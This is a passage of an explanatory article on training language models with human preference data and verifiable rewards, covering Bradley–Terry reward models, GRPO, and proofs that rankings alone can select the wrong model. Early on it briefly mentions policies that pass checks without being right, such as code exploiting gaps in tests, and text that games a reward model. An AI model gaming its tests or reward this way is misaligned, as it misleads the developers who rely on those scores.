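# Reinforcement learning from human judgement: grounded scores and other answers to the limits of preference data

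## Where the reward comes from when no program can check the answer

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by rating each of its attempts at a task with a number, called the reward, and changing the system so that highly rated attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, to make the model useful and well behaved. If the task is a mathematics problem, a program can set the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known one. No program can do that for a research report, a travel plan or a short story, so the reward has to be based on what people think of the result. It is still an open problem which judgements to collect from people and how to turn them into a reward.

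### One training step

Suppose the prompt is "How many divisors does 360 have?", and the right answer is 24. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one each time it runs. In four runs, it produces one answer that works through the prime factors and reaches 24, and three that go wrong along the way. A program checks the last line of each answer and gives the correct one a reward of 1 and the others 0. The update then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the text of the correct answer becomes slightly more probable and the text of the others slightly less. Training repeats this over thousands of prompts.

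How hard to push each answer depends on the algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeek-Math model. It rewards each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and $A_i$, the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and how strongly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) presents the version in which a checking program sets each $r_i$ to 1 or 0. In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. *DeepDiver* (2025), a paper on training models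 to search the web, describes the group's average as a dynamic baseline. This average replaces the second network that an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses to estimate the expected reward. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Rewards that a program can compute

A reward of this kind is called a verifiable reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists where it applies: mathematics, code that must pass tests, formal proofs, factual questions with answers in a database, and games with a winner. RLVR is attractive because no learned model scores the answer, so the policy has none to fool. A policy can still find an answer that passes the check without being right, such as code that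 exploits a gap in the tests.

Checkers also take work to write. *UI-Mate* (2026) extends verifiable rewards to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each task needs a starting state, a reachable finished state, and a checking program that returns 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Writing these by hand is laborious, so the researchers automated it. They then had to add a stage of testing and repair, because a checker can accept the reference solution and still fail to test what the instruction requires.

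*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes deep research, trip planning and creative writing as tasks where success comes in many degrees and a person must judge the outcome. For example, a model might search the web and write several pages on whether a city should subsidise heat pumps. One report might cite the right studies but bury the conclusion, while another reads well but omits the most important study. Neither is simply correct or incorrect, and a third could be better than both in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

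Researchers have partly extended verifiable rewards to tasks whose answers no program can check. One approach trains a language model to decide whether an answer is equivalent to a reference answer, even when the wording differs. But *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) points out that these experiments used short answers, of nearly ten words. They don't show whether the approach works for a report of several pages.

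### Learning a reward from people

The established method for judged tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. A person could not score everything these systems did, because they needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead collected a modest number of human judgements, trained a second network, called the reward model, to predict them, and used its predictions as the reward.

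Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3, a text predictor, to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking produced many comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

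*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example of a pair of answers from a public dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking the latest sources. The person comparing them prefers the second, and the dataset records that choice.

To get from choices to numbers, RLHF assumes that each answer has a hidden value and that people choose the more valuable answer more often, the wider the gap. The usual form of the assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

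$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

In words, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between the two answers' values. Equal values give 50%, a difference of 1 in favour of $y_1$ gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

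The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that returns a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31, with a larger correction, if the model scores the chosen answer one point below.

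The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for the two answers in a pair, so adding the same amount to every reward does not change the fit, as Liu and colleagues note. The amount can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt and the addition cancels. The comparisons therefore do not determine the zero point of the scale. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores so that the answers the contractors wrote averaged zero.

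In the last stage the reward model takes the place of the checking program. The policy draws answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO updates the policy. There is one addition:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, trained on a limited range of answers. Without the penalty, the policy will eventually produce strange text that scores well but that no person would like.

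The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But their judgements were rougher than this result might suggest. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, and a reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group with 70% accuracy.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular shortcut of the same name (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It adjusts the policy directly to make the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. DPO makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO also keeps the pull towards the starting model implicitly, because its loss measures every probability against that model.

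### Why people compare instead of scoring

Suppose someone reads two plans for three days in Lisbon and says that plan B is better than plan A. That is ordinal data, which gives only the order. If she scores plan A 4 out of 10 and plan B 9, that is cardinal data, which also shows how good each plan is and how far apart they are. The ordinal data would be the same if she had scored them 8 and 9.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook whose current version dates from September 2026, traces the method back to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions one after another. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips instead, mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Comparisons were also quick. The clips were one or two seconds long, and contractors took three to five seconds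 over each pair. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, given in under an hour.

The same team tested learning from comparisons against learning from exact scores, using a program that knew the true reward to supply both in place of a human. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that a network had trouble predicting it. On the Atari games, where the team had clipped the rewards so that little more than their sign remained, neither kind of data worked consistently better. The experiment is evidence about how easily a network fits each kind of data, but it can't settle whether people use number scales inconsistently, since no person supplied the scores.

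Comparisons were also convenient for language models because judging text is easier than writing it. Someone who could not write a good poem about a goldfish can often say which of two is better. But much of what people record about the strength of their preferences is never used in training. Early versions of the Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which records more than a ranking does. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, part of a course based on his book, that in practice almost everyone reduces such data to a chosen and a rejected answer before training and keeps the ratings separately. Similarly, InstructGPT's contractors rated answers from 1 to 7 as well as ranking them, and the team trained the reward model on the rankings and used the ratings to evaluate the models.

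### How far each kind of reward has carried current models

Most leading developers now train on both preferences and verifiable rewards. Lambert describes preference training as mostly improving style and meeting subtle wishes that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. Verifiable rewards, in this account, are the newer stage and raise performance where answers can be checked. The balance has shifted quickly towards verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and then only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, which made reasoning by reinforcement learning famous in 2025, relied mainly on a large training run on checkable problems, then used preference reward models alongside more checkable problems in a final stage to refine the result.

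By 2026 several developers had switched to training a set of specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own field, and then using them all to teach a single model. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. Zhao and colleagues also divide the methods' achievements by field, crediting verifiable rewards with the greatest advances in reasoning, tool use and agentic work, and RLHF with instruction-following and safety.

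*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested whether skill learned on checkable problems carries over to open-ended tasks such as reports and stories, by separately varying the prompts a model trains on and the kind of reward it gets. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model and grew as the prompts became more open-ended, while training with a checking program levelled off whatever the prompts. This gives little reason to expect that verifiable rewards will solve the problem of judged tasks. Surprisingly, training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with a checker. That second finding may not hold for the largest training runs, because the models tested had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and answered in a single turn without extended reasoning.

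Zhao and colleagues argue that collecting far more comparisons would not be enough, because training on rankings can produce a poor model even when the rankings are unlimited and free of error. They call for "grounded human scoring and algorithmic innovations". A grounded score is tied to something outside the comparison at hand, so that a point means the same on every prompt. The algorithm matters as much as the score. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so when it has only two answers to a prompt, it computes the same advantages for scores of 4 and 9 as for scores of 8 and 9. A developer could pay for careful cardinal judgements and lose the size of the difference in this step. For training on judged outcomes to work, developers need to consider what to ask people together with what the algorithm should do with the answers.

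## Why rankings alone can select the wrong model

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi base their argument on a simplified account of post-training. They assume that a pretrained model already has a fixed set of strategies for producing an answer, such as replying at once or working step by step and going back to check, and that post-training only changes which strategy the model uses for each prompt.

A model has three parts, $(\phi, g, \mathcal{S})$. The function $\phi$ maps each prompt to one of a limited number of internal states. The function $g$ assigns each state a strategy, or a lottery over several strategies. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the strategies, which Zhao and colleagues call circuits. Post-training can change $\phi$ and $g$ but not $\mathcal{S}$. There are far more possible prompts than internal states, so many prompts share a state and the model treats them alike. A model that learns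 to re-check its work on hard logic puzzles will also re-check it on some easy ones, where checking only makes the answer longer.

DeepSeek R1 seems to behave like this. Zhao and colleagues gave it ten mathematics and logic problems and had Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model, find each point where R1 backtracked, or returned to an earlier step. In the vast majority of cases, there was no error to correct. The sample is small, and the researchers only spot-checked Gemini's labels, but the result is consistent with R1 having learned to backtrack often without learning when it needs to.

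A model that can't choose separately for every prompt has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others. Making these tradeoffs well requires knowing how much each gain and loss matters, and a ranking of the answers to one prompt doesn't contain that information.

### Three prompts, three strategies

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this in their Example 3.2. Three prompts lead to the same internal state, so the model has to use one strategy for all of them. Strategy A is excellent on the first two prompts and worthless on the last, and B is the reverse. C is a compromise whose value depends on two numbers between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

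| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, in general | 1 − α | 1 − α | β | 2 − 2α + β |
| C, if α = 0.1 and β = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| C, if α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, C is the best strategy. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, C is the worst by a wide margin. But in both cases the rankings are A, C, B on prompts 1 and 2, and B, C, A on prompt 3. Even an annotator with perfect judgement could not reveal which case is real by comparing these answers, however many comparisons they made. An algorithm that receives only the comparisons therefore has to make the same choice in both cases.

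RLHF chooses A both times. In this setting it is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate points for its place on each ballot. With three candidates, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. A gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, C gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and B gets 0 + 0 + 2 = 2.

The equivalence comes from the way the Bradley–Terry model fits comparisons. Suppose the reward model has to give each strategy a single reward $r$ across the three prompts. The fit is best when, for every strategy $i$, the number of wins that the formula predicts equals the number of wins in the data:

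$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \text{wins}_i$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between strategies $i$ and $j$. If annotators compare every pair equally often, a strategy with more wins must get a higher reward. The number of wins is the strategy's Borda score. With one comparison of each pair on each prompt, A wins four of its six comparisons, C wins three and B wins two. The fitted rewards are about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

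The same problem can arise with a real reward model, even though it reads the prompt and could give A a high reward on prompt 1 and a low one on prompt 3. Error-free comparisons don't determine the gaps between the rewards. If the reward model spaces the three strategies evenly on every prompt, their totals reproduce the Borda order and A wins again.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as an election in which the prompts are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. A model that can sort prompts into several internal states is like a country that can draw several electoral districts, each electing its own candidate. Earlier work on RLHF treated the annotators as the voters, so the problem came from disagreement among them. When the prompts are the voters, the problem remains even if one person makes every judgement and never changes their mind.

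Rankings would be enough in this example if the model could recognise each prompt and choose a strategy for each one separately. It would use A on the first two prompts and B on the last, for a total of 3. It would only need to know which strategy is best on each prompt, and the rankings include that information. So the argument depends on the model having to treat different prompts alike, and the problem should be smaller for a model that distinguishes prompts more finely.

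It would also help in this example to ask annotators to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. Suppose annotators call a tie whenever the values differ by less than 0.2, and the rule splits the points between tied strategies. When C is worth 2.3, it now ties with A on the first two prompts, beats A on the last, and wins the Borda count. When C is worth 0.3, A wins. The threshold works because it gives the algorithm some information about the size of the gaps. But Zhao and colleagues expect it to work only for a narrow set of problems where a coarse notion of success is good enough.

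### How large the loss can be

Choosing A in the example is not a disaster. If C is worth 2.3, the model achieves 2 where 2.3 was possible, and even the most unfavourable $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only bring C's total close to 3. Choosing C would be riskier, since C could turn out to be worth almost nothing. To find out how bad things can get in general, Zhao and colleagues use a measure from the theory of voting called distortion:

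$$\text{distortion} = \max_{u}\; \frac{\text{average utility of the best achievable model}}{\text{average utility of the model that training returns}}$$

The maximum is over all utilities $u$ (assignments of values to answers) that fit the rankings. A distortion of 1 means no value is lost, and a distortion of 3 means the result can have as little as a third of the best possible value.

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006, and *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys later work. It opens with an example in which half the voters prefer option *a* and half prefer option *b*. Suppose the rule breaks the tie by picking *a*. The voters who prefer *a* may value both options at about 1/2, while the others value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. The average value is then about 1/4 for *a* and 3/4 for *b*, so the choice falls short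 by a factor of about 3.

The factor grows with the number of options. Voting theorists usually assume that values are not negative and that each voter's values add up to 1. Anshelevich and colleagues report that, under these assumptions, the best rule that doesn't use chance has a distortion of order $m^2$ for $m$ options. Rules that may choose by lottery do better, but none has a distortion below the order of $\sqrt{m}$.

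Under the Borda count, the best strategy can be worth any number of times more than the winner. Suppose there are three prompts and four strategies, A, B, C and D. On each prompt, a different one of A, B and C is worth 1, the other strategies are worth 0, and D is ranked second. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to fourth place, D gets 6 points in total. If A, B and C share the remaining 12 points equally, they get 4 each, and D wins although it is worth nothing on any prompt. The Borda count can therefore choose a worthless compromise as well as pass over a good one.

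Theorem 3.3 of Zhao and colleagues brings the $\sqrt{m}$ result to post-training. For any pretrained model, and any algorithm that learns only from rankings, there is a set of values for which the distortion is at least of the order of $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of strategies. This holds for unlimited, error-free rankings, even if all values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 over the strategies on each prompt. (A further theorem covers one kind of noisy choice, and another shows that a few numerical scores would remove most of the distortion.)

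The theorem requires far more prompts than strategies or internal states. Otherwise the model could have a strategy for every prompt, or send each prompt to the strategy that suits it best. The full version also requires the number of prompts to be large compared with the logarithm of the number of possible functions $\phi$, which limits how finely training can adjust the sorting of prompts.

The proof constructs a task on which the algorithm is bound to do badly:

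1. Divide the prompts at random into $k$ groups. If there are enough prompts, some division leaves every group spread fairly evenly over the internal states, however the model sorts prompts into states. The model then can't tell the groups apart.
2. Let the prompts in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, those in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on, with the remaining strategies in a fixed order. The algorithm receives these rankings and returns a model.
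3. Look at what this model does in one internal state. Its probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of the $k$ favourite strategies has a probability of $1/k$ or less.
4. Only now set the values. In this state, let the prompts whose favourite the model neglects value it at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. Let all the other prompts value every strategy about equally, at $1/m$. These values fit the rankings, so the algorithm had no way to rule them out.

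With 100 strategies and 10 groups, the neglected group contains about a tenth of the prompts, and the model serves it well at most a tenth of the time. This group contributes 0.01 to the average utility and the other prompts contribute 0.009, for a total of 0.019. A model that always used the neglected strategy would achieve 0.109, about 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the factor is about 51.

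### A proof with two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm restricted to comparisons can always return the model that the developer likes best of those it is possible to train (Theorem 4.1). The proof uses only two models and two prompts.

Suppose one prompt asks for the dose of a medicine and the other for a birthday invitation. Model 1 gives the right dose and a clumsy invitation, while model 2 gives a wrong dose and a charming invitation. A hospital would choose model 1, and a greeting-card company might choose model 2. But both would rank the two responses to each prompt the same way, because both prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the charming invitation to the clumsy one. The algorithm receives identical data from both customers, so it returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the model it likes less.

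This proof requires only a choice between models that are better on different prompts, so it doesn't depend on circuits or a fixed set of strategies. It shows that the wrong choice is possible, but not how much worse the chosen model can be.

The rankings also leave out different information in the two examples. In the example with A, B and C, the best strategy on each prompt is worth 1 and the worst 0, so all three prompts have the same scale, but the rankings don't show where C lies between the extremes. In the example with the medicine and the invitation, each prompt has only two answers, so there is no middle position, and the missing information is how much one prompt matters compared with the other.

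Whitfill and Slocum state exactly how much information would be enough. Two reward functions order all possible models in the same way if, and only if,

$$r^{(1)}(x,y) = a\,r^{(2)}(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

Comparisons don't determine the zero point $b(x)$ on each prompt, but this does no harm because $b(x)$ can vary between prompts. The factor $a$, however, must be the same for every prompt. If a reward model doubles the reward differences on prompts about invitations but not on those about medicines, it can reverse the choice between two models. Comparisons without noise put no limit on how much the differences on each prompt are stretched.

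They also looked for trade-offs in an actual DPO training run by tracking the loss on 100 validation prompts held out from training. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it had started. This fits the idea that training makes the model do worse on some prompts to do better on others, without any information on whether the trade is worth it. It is weaker evidence that the model *had* to make that trade, because the loss on a held-out prompt can also rise when the model generalises badly or the annotator's choice was odd.

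### Worst cases and the position of zero

Theorem 3.3 concerns the worst possible values, which the proof constructs by dividing the prompts into groups at random, so that no feature of a prompt indicates its group. Real prompts are usually easier to tell apart. For example, a request for a dose looks very different from a request for an invitation, so a model can easily learn to treat them differently. The theorem should matter most where the model can't determine in advance what a prompt needs, as when R1 can't detect whether its last step contains an error.

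More structure in the values can also shrink the distortion. Anshelevich and colleagues study elections in which voters and candidates are points in a space and each voter ranks the candidates by distance. A suitable rule that uses only these rankings always picks a winner whose total distance from the voters is at most 3 times the minimum, however many candidates there are. It isn't clear that prompts and strategies can be placed in such a space, but the contrast shows how much the $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$ result depends on letting the values be almost anything.

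Another difficulty is that distortion is a ratio, so its size depends on where zero is set. In the case with 100 strategies, the model achieved 0.019 when 0.109 was possible, a ratio of 5.7. Adding 1 to the value of every answer reduces the ratio to about 1.09. Whitfill and Slocum prove a condition under which this addition doesn't change which model is better. The size of the distortion is therefore meaningful only if zero has a definite meaning, for example an answer with no use at all. Even that definition is awkward for a wrong medical answer, which may be worse than no answer and so should have a negative value.

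Unlike the ratio, the difference between the two averages doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set. In the same construction, the difference falls from 0.09 with 100 strategies to about 0.01 with 10,000, while the ratio rises from 5.7 to 51. The difference is larger with only two groups of prompts, because the neglected group then contains half the prompts. The model serves that group well at most half the time, so the loss is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer would notice a loss of that size, but it doesn't keep growing with the number of strategies. Neither objection refutes the claim that rankings can select the wrong model, but whether the damage grows with the model's complexity depends much more on how one measures it.

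### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The most disputed premise is that post-training only chooses among strategies the model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews both sides. The best-known evidence for the premise comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), who let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning were far ahead on a single attempt, but the base models often caught up when given enough attempts. This suggests that training made rare successes common without creating new ones.

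*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests the same idea on a small scale, using 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong and its trained version got right. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. However, Qu points out that a model can reach a right answer by accident if it has enough attempts, particularly when the answer is short. In the same experiments, reasoning also improved modestly after much longer training, from 30% to 41% of answers correct.

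Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to rebuild a trained model from its base model. They had the base model, which has 4 billion parameters, write solutions to 120 competition problems. They replaced its next token (a word or part of a word) with the trained model's most likely token only where the two differed. These replacements affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model favour its own most likely answers more strongly didn't help on these problems.

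In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models towards a few behaviours, such as checking a result, at moments that a trained model indicated. This recovered about 76% of the gain from training for models trained purely with reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained to imitate another model's worked solutions. So imitation training, which is also part of post-training, seems to add behaviours that the base model lacks.

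These results support the idea that reinforcement learning selects, but they fit less well with the idea that it selects crudely. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from a general habit of backtracking, even if it backtracks somewhat indiscriminately. If that fully explained the benefit, inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule should produce much of it, but Zhang and colleagues tried several such rules and none did. The trained models appear to have learned fairly detailed distinctions about *when* to do something, and the more detailed these are, the fewer trade-offs between prompts the models have to make.

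The evidence for new abilities comes mostly from tasks that combine known skills. Qu describes 2025 experiments in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to apply one to the other's output. The models learned the combination and could transfer it to new settings. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models solved larger puzzles than they had trained on, with solutions structured in ways they had not seen. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that training on solvable sub-tasks can build lines of reasoning that the base model lacked. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which long training with periodic policy resets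 led to new strategies.

But models don't always learn to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning took a model from solving chains of two sub-problems to solving chains of three to five, but only if it had already studied some two-part examples. Without them it made no progress, although it had mastered the individual skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems designed to test generalisation, accuracy on problems that need a new kind of solution stayed near zero in most settings.

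Qu argues that the answer depends on the state of the base model. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning makes that solution more frequent. If it has all the component skills but never combines them successfully, every attempt gets the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. A few worked examples of the combination can then be enough to get learning started. Qu's experiments support this, but they used artificial tasks and three small models. The evidence on both sides comes from mathematics, puzzles and other tasks with checkable answers, and much of it from models far smaller than the leading ones. We can therefore infer little from it about how a model learns to write a better research report.

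Zhao and colleagues' premise is therefore probably too strong, but a weaker one would support their conclusion. If training adds strategies, the set $\mathcal{S}$ grows, and the lower bound on distortion rises with its size. A model with newly learned strategies still has to select where to use them. Whitfill and Slocum's proof applies to any collection of models that training could produce, whether or not their abilities are new.

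### What an annotator does with careful reasoning

Zhao and colleagues think their result explains why RLHF did so little for reasoning. Backtracking resembles strategy C with $\alpha = 0.1$. It is slightly worse on easy prompts, where it only adds length, and much better on hard ones, where it catches mistakes. If most prompts are easy, it loses most of its comparisons even though it has the highest total.

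They tested whether annotators would mark it down. According to their appendix, they took 50 questions from each of two test sets, MATH (competition mathematics) and LiveBench (here mostly reasoning puzzles), and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers to each, with sampling set to produce very varied text. From the correct answers, they picked one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro then acted as the annotator, using either the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues had given to the InstructGPT contractors or a minimal request to say which answer was better.

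The main comparison paired the longest answer that backtracked with the shortest that did not. One variant used the shortest answer of each kind to reduce the effect of length. Another replaced the annotator with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model. The table shows how often the annotator chose the answer *without* backtracking.

| Comparison | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
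| Main comparison | InstructGPT's | 52% | 78% |
| Main comparison | Minimal | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest answers of both kinds | InstructGPT's | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest answers of both kinds | Minimal | 70% | 78% |
| Reasoning model as annotator | InstructGPT's | 74% | 72% |
| Reasoning model as annotator | Minimal | 78% | 78% |

The direct answer won in every row. On LiveBench with InstructGPT's instructions, its lead was only 52% to 41%, which could easily arise by chance with 50 questions, but the preference on MATH is hard to dismiss as chance. The dislike of backtracking was generally weaker under the longer instructions, so part of it depends on what annotators are told to look for. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers could instruct annotators to reward backtracking.

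These numbers are limited evidence because the annotator was a language model, and people might choose differently. The study also used only pairs in which both answers were correct. Backtracking is useful on questions where the direct answer is wrong, and the study deliberately excluded those. It therefore supports the claim that backtracking loses on prompts where it isn't needed, but doesn't measure how often it would win elsewhere.

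The annotator in the example with three prompts read the reasoning as well as the answer. Reasoning models usually work out a solution in a separate passage before the final answer, so a developer can show annotators only the answer. In the example, this amounts to setting $\alpha$ to 0, since nobody sees the extra length. C then ties with A on the first two prompts and beats it on the last. If tied strategies share their points, C gets 4 in the Borda count, A gets 3 and B gets 2, so the rankings now select the right strategy.

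Hiding the reasoning helps less when the caution shows in the product itself. For example, a model might look for a second source for every important figure in a research report and explain any disagreement between the sources. On a well-settled question, this adds two pages that don't help the reader, and the shorter report wins the comparison. The same checking may prevent a serious mistake when the question is disputed. An annotator who ranks the reports on each question records one loss and one win for this model, so the training data doesn't show how much more the mistake matters than the two extra pages.

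## Whether noisy comparisons already reveal strength of preference

The theorem about rankings assumes that annotators always choose consistently. Real annotators don't, and the main reply to the theorem is that their inconsistency is useful. If people choose one answer over another 62% of the time, the two are probably close in value, but if they choose it 99% of the time, it is probably much better. The frequencies would then show how much better one answer is than another, which error-free rankings do not.

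The example with three prompts shows how this could work. Strategy A was worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three prompts, and B was worth 0, 0 and 1. With error-free comparisons, RLHF chose A whether the compromise C was very good or nearly worthless. Now suppose that people choose an answer with probability $\sigma(5\,\Delta u)$, where $\Delta u$ is how much more it is worth than the alternative and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows what share of its comparisons each strategy wins.

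| Value of C on the three prompts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 | 55% | 33% | 62% |
| 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | 72% | 46% | 32% |

C now wins when it is the best strategy and comes last when it is the worst. When C is good, A beats it only 62% of the time on the first two prompts, because A and C differ by 0.1. On the third prompt they differ by 0.5, and C beats A 92% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that noisy comparisons may already reveal strength of preference. They cite two 2023 results, by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao and by Wang, Liu and Jin, in which the variability of people's choices provides enough information to learn an optimal policy. Both results assume that the odds of choosing an answer grow exponentially with its advantage in value.

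### What the frequencies determine

A more general form of the assumption is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(k\,\Delta u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad k\,\Delta u = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here $k$ describes how reliably people act on a difference in value, $\Delta u$. An answer that wins 88% of the time has $k\,\Delta u = 2$, but $\Delta u$ could be 0.1 with a $k$ of 20, or 0.8 with a $k$ of 2.5. With more comparisons, we could estimate the 88% more precisely, but we still couldn't separate $k$ from $\Delta u$.

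This is harmless under Whitfill and Slocum's condition if $k$ is the same on every prompt. If $k$ varies, it stretches the differences on some prompts more than on others.

In the case where C is the best strategy, suppose $k$ is 20 on the first two prompts and 1 on the third. Even a reward model that fits every frequency perfectly will give A rewards of 20, 20 and 0, for a total of 40, and C rewards of 18, 18 and 0.5, for a total of 36.5. Training on these rewards selects A, although the true totals are 2 for A and 2.3 for C.

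$k$ is likely to vary, because some differences are much easier to see than others. Whitfill and Slocum contrast a spelling error with a medical error. Suppose 98% of annotators prefer the answer without the spelling mistake, because the mistake is easy to see. On another prompt, one answer gives a dangerous dose, but only 60% of annotators choose the safe answer, because few of them know the right dose. Under the logistic formula, the spelling mistake then appears to matter almost ten times as much as the dose. If both errors were obvious and the correct answers each won 98% of the time, the formula would treat the errors as equally serious, which is also wrong.

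Zhao and colleagues make a similar objection about reasoning. They doubt that noise reveals the strength of a preference when annotators compare an answer that backtracks with one that doesn't. An annotator might choose the shorter answer every time, even though the extra length adds only a few seconds of reading.

They also point out that even if noise and strength of preference are consistently related, a developer would have to know the relationship in advance. Comparisons can't reveal it, because another curve with differently spaced values can fit the same choices. Testing the relationship requires some other measure of value, and valuations researchers have measured directly do not fit the logistic curve, as a later section describes.

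### When choices follow ratios

Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 uses a different rule of choice, which is just as simple:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2}$$

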